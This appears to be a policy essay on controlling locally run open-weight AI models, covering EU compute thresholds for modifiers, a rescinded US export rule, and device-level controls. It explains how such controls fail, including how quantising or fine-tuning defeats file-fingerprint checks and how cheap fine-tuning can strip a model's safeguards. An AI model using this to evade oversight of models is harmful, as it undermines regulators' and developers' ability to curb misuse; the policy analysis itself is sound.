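EU law could in principle treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one. In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) explained how to estimate training compute and said that a modifier takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that this will happen only in exceptional circumstances and that most fine-tuning will not qualify.

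If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute training the original model took, the line becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk (the most capable category) and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. The table compares these lines with the fine-tuning run above. The first row assumes that the developer trained the 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.

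| Original model | One-third line (FLOP) | RTX 5090 card-years | Number of example runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, known compute | 9 × 10^23 | 450 | 170,000 |
| Systemic risk, unknown compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,700 | 620,000 |
| Other general-purpose, unknown compute | 3.3 × 10^22 | 17 | 6,200 |

One person with one GPU cannot reach the lowest compute threshold. A volunteer network could, since training Pluralis-8B took 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Freshfields says that when several parties develop a model together, the provider is typically the coordinator, or sometimes the group itself. That would probably identify who is responsible in a network with an operator, but it helps less if nobody coordinates the work.

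A modifier who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the modification and its training data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the duties for that category, including notifying the Commission. These duties apply to models placed on the EU market, so they are even less likely to apply to a person who adapts a model purely for private use.

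The one-third threshold sensibly spares small developers paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the test is whether a change is significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the Commission expects to judge this case by case. The Commission might therefore examine a modification that removed a model's safeguards using little compute, but someone would first have to bring the modified model to its attention.

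BIS announced in January 2025 that the US AI Diffusion Rule would require a licence to export the weights, or parameters, of certain advanced closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

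The second exemption would have made the control short-lived for any given model. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, a new closed model would on average stop being controlled about four months after its release. The exemption still made sense, because restricting a closed model achieves little when a better one is free to download.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule before rescinding it in November 2026, so the control had no practical effect. Even if enforced, it would have protected closed models from transfer abroad without restricting what people ran at home.

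### Controls on the device

Governments could instead try to control models on the device or just before they reach it. The table lists the main options and what happens to each on a jailbroken device.

| Control | Who applies it | Effect on a jailbroken device |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and limits before release | Developer | Unchanged, but only for future models |
| Removing a model from download sites | Website | Unchanged, but existing copies still work |
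| App-store rules | Apple, Google and other stores | None, because the owner can install other apps |
| Check in the operating system | Maker of the operating system | None, if the owner can remove it |
| Attestation to an online service | Service provider | The service can refuse the device, but the model still runs |
| On-chip meter | Chip manufacturer | May still work, but ordinary home use is too small to trigger it |

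App-store rules would have the most effect on phones, where many owners install apps only from the official store. They would have little effect on gaming computers, whose owners routinely install software from elsewhere.

An operating system could look for known model files by their digital fingerprints, as antivirus software does for known viruses. But compressing a model from 16 bits per weight to 4 changes the file completely, and every fine-tuned version is a new file. The check would therefore miss many copies, even on devices whose owners were not trying to avoid it.

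A downloaded model doesn't need a server, so attestation fails against it, just as console bans fail against owners who stay offline. *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4* describes a small version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 that runs entirely on a phone, even in airplane mode.

On-chip metering is harder for an owner to remove, but it limits arithmetic, and generating text for one user takes little of it. An RTX 5090 can read the example model's 16 GB of parameters about 110 times a second, so it can generate at most about 110 tokens a second for a single user. At that rate it does about 3% of the arithmetic it is rated for, so the 5% yearly allowance discussed earlier would let the owner generate text day and night. Generating text for an hour a day would use about 0.13% of the card's yearly capacity, a tenth of what the gamer in that example needs, so no allowance could stop home AI use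 without also stopping games.

The remaining controls apply before release. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities, withhold it if the results are bad, or remove hazardous material from the training data. Removing material is probably more durable than training a model to refuse, because a fine-tuner would have to supply the missing knowledge. These controls don't affect models that people have already downloaded, and they depend on nearly every leading developer taking part. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, over which the US and the EU have limited influence.

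### Oversight and private use

People who worry about local models point to the loss of oversight. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, suspend accounts and fix a fault for all users at once, but the developer of a downloaded model cannot. In a report summarised in its *Open-weight models* list, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 probably needs a server, but if small models keep catching up, gaming cards may be able to run one with similar abilities in a year or so.

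Supporters of local models value the same lack of outside control. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy, security and the ability to inspect and modify a model among the reasons people choose open ones. Mozilla surveyed more than 950 developers and found that cost and privacy were their main reasons for choosing a model. It also reports that 47 countries restrict foreign processing for critical work. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but the privacy benefit is real. A doctor can summarise patient notes on a home computer without sending them to anyone, and a check that reported what the model was doing would remove much of that benefit.

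Many supporters also argue that misuse is easier to stop at a later step. The Firefox attacks worked only because the fixes were public before users had them, so releasing updates faster would protect people whichever model an attacker used. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus would need laboratory materials, and suppliers can screen their customers. This argument is persuasive where such a step exists, but weaker for fraud or fake sexual images, which a person can produce and send from one computer, leaving the police to act after the harm.

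How much the lag helps depends on the harm. Six to twelve months is enough time to patch a browser, and perhaps to add screening at laboratory suppliers, if someone tests the best models early and acts on the results. The lag is much less useful when there is no good defence against what a model can do. The only effective control is then to withhold the model, which would also deny it to the doctor.
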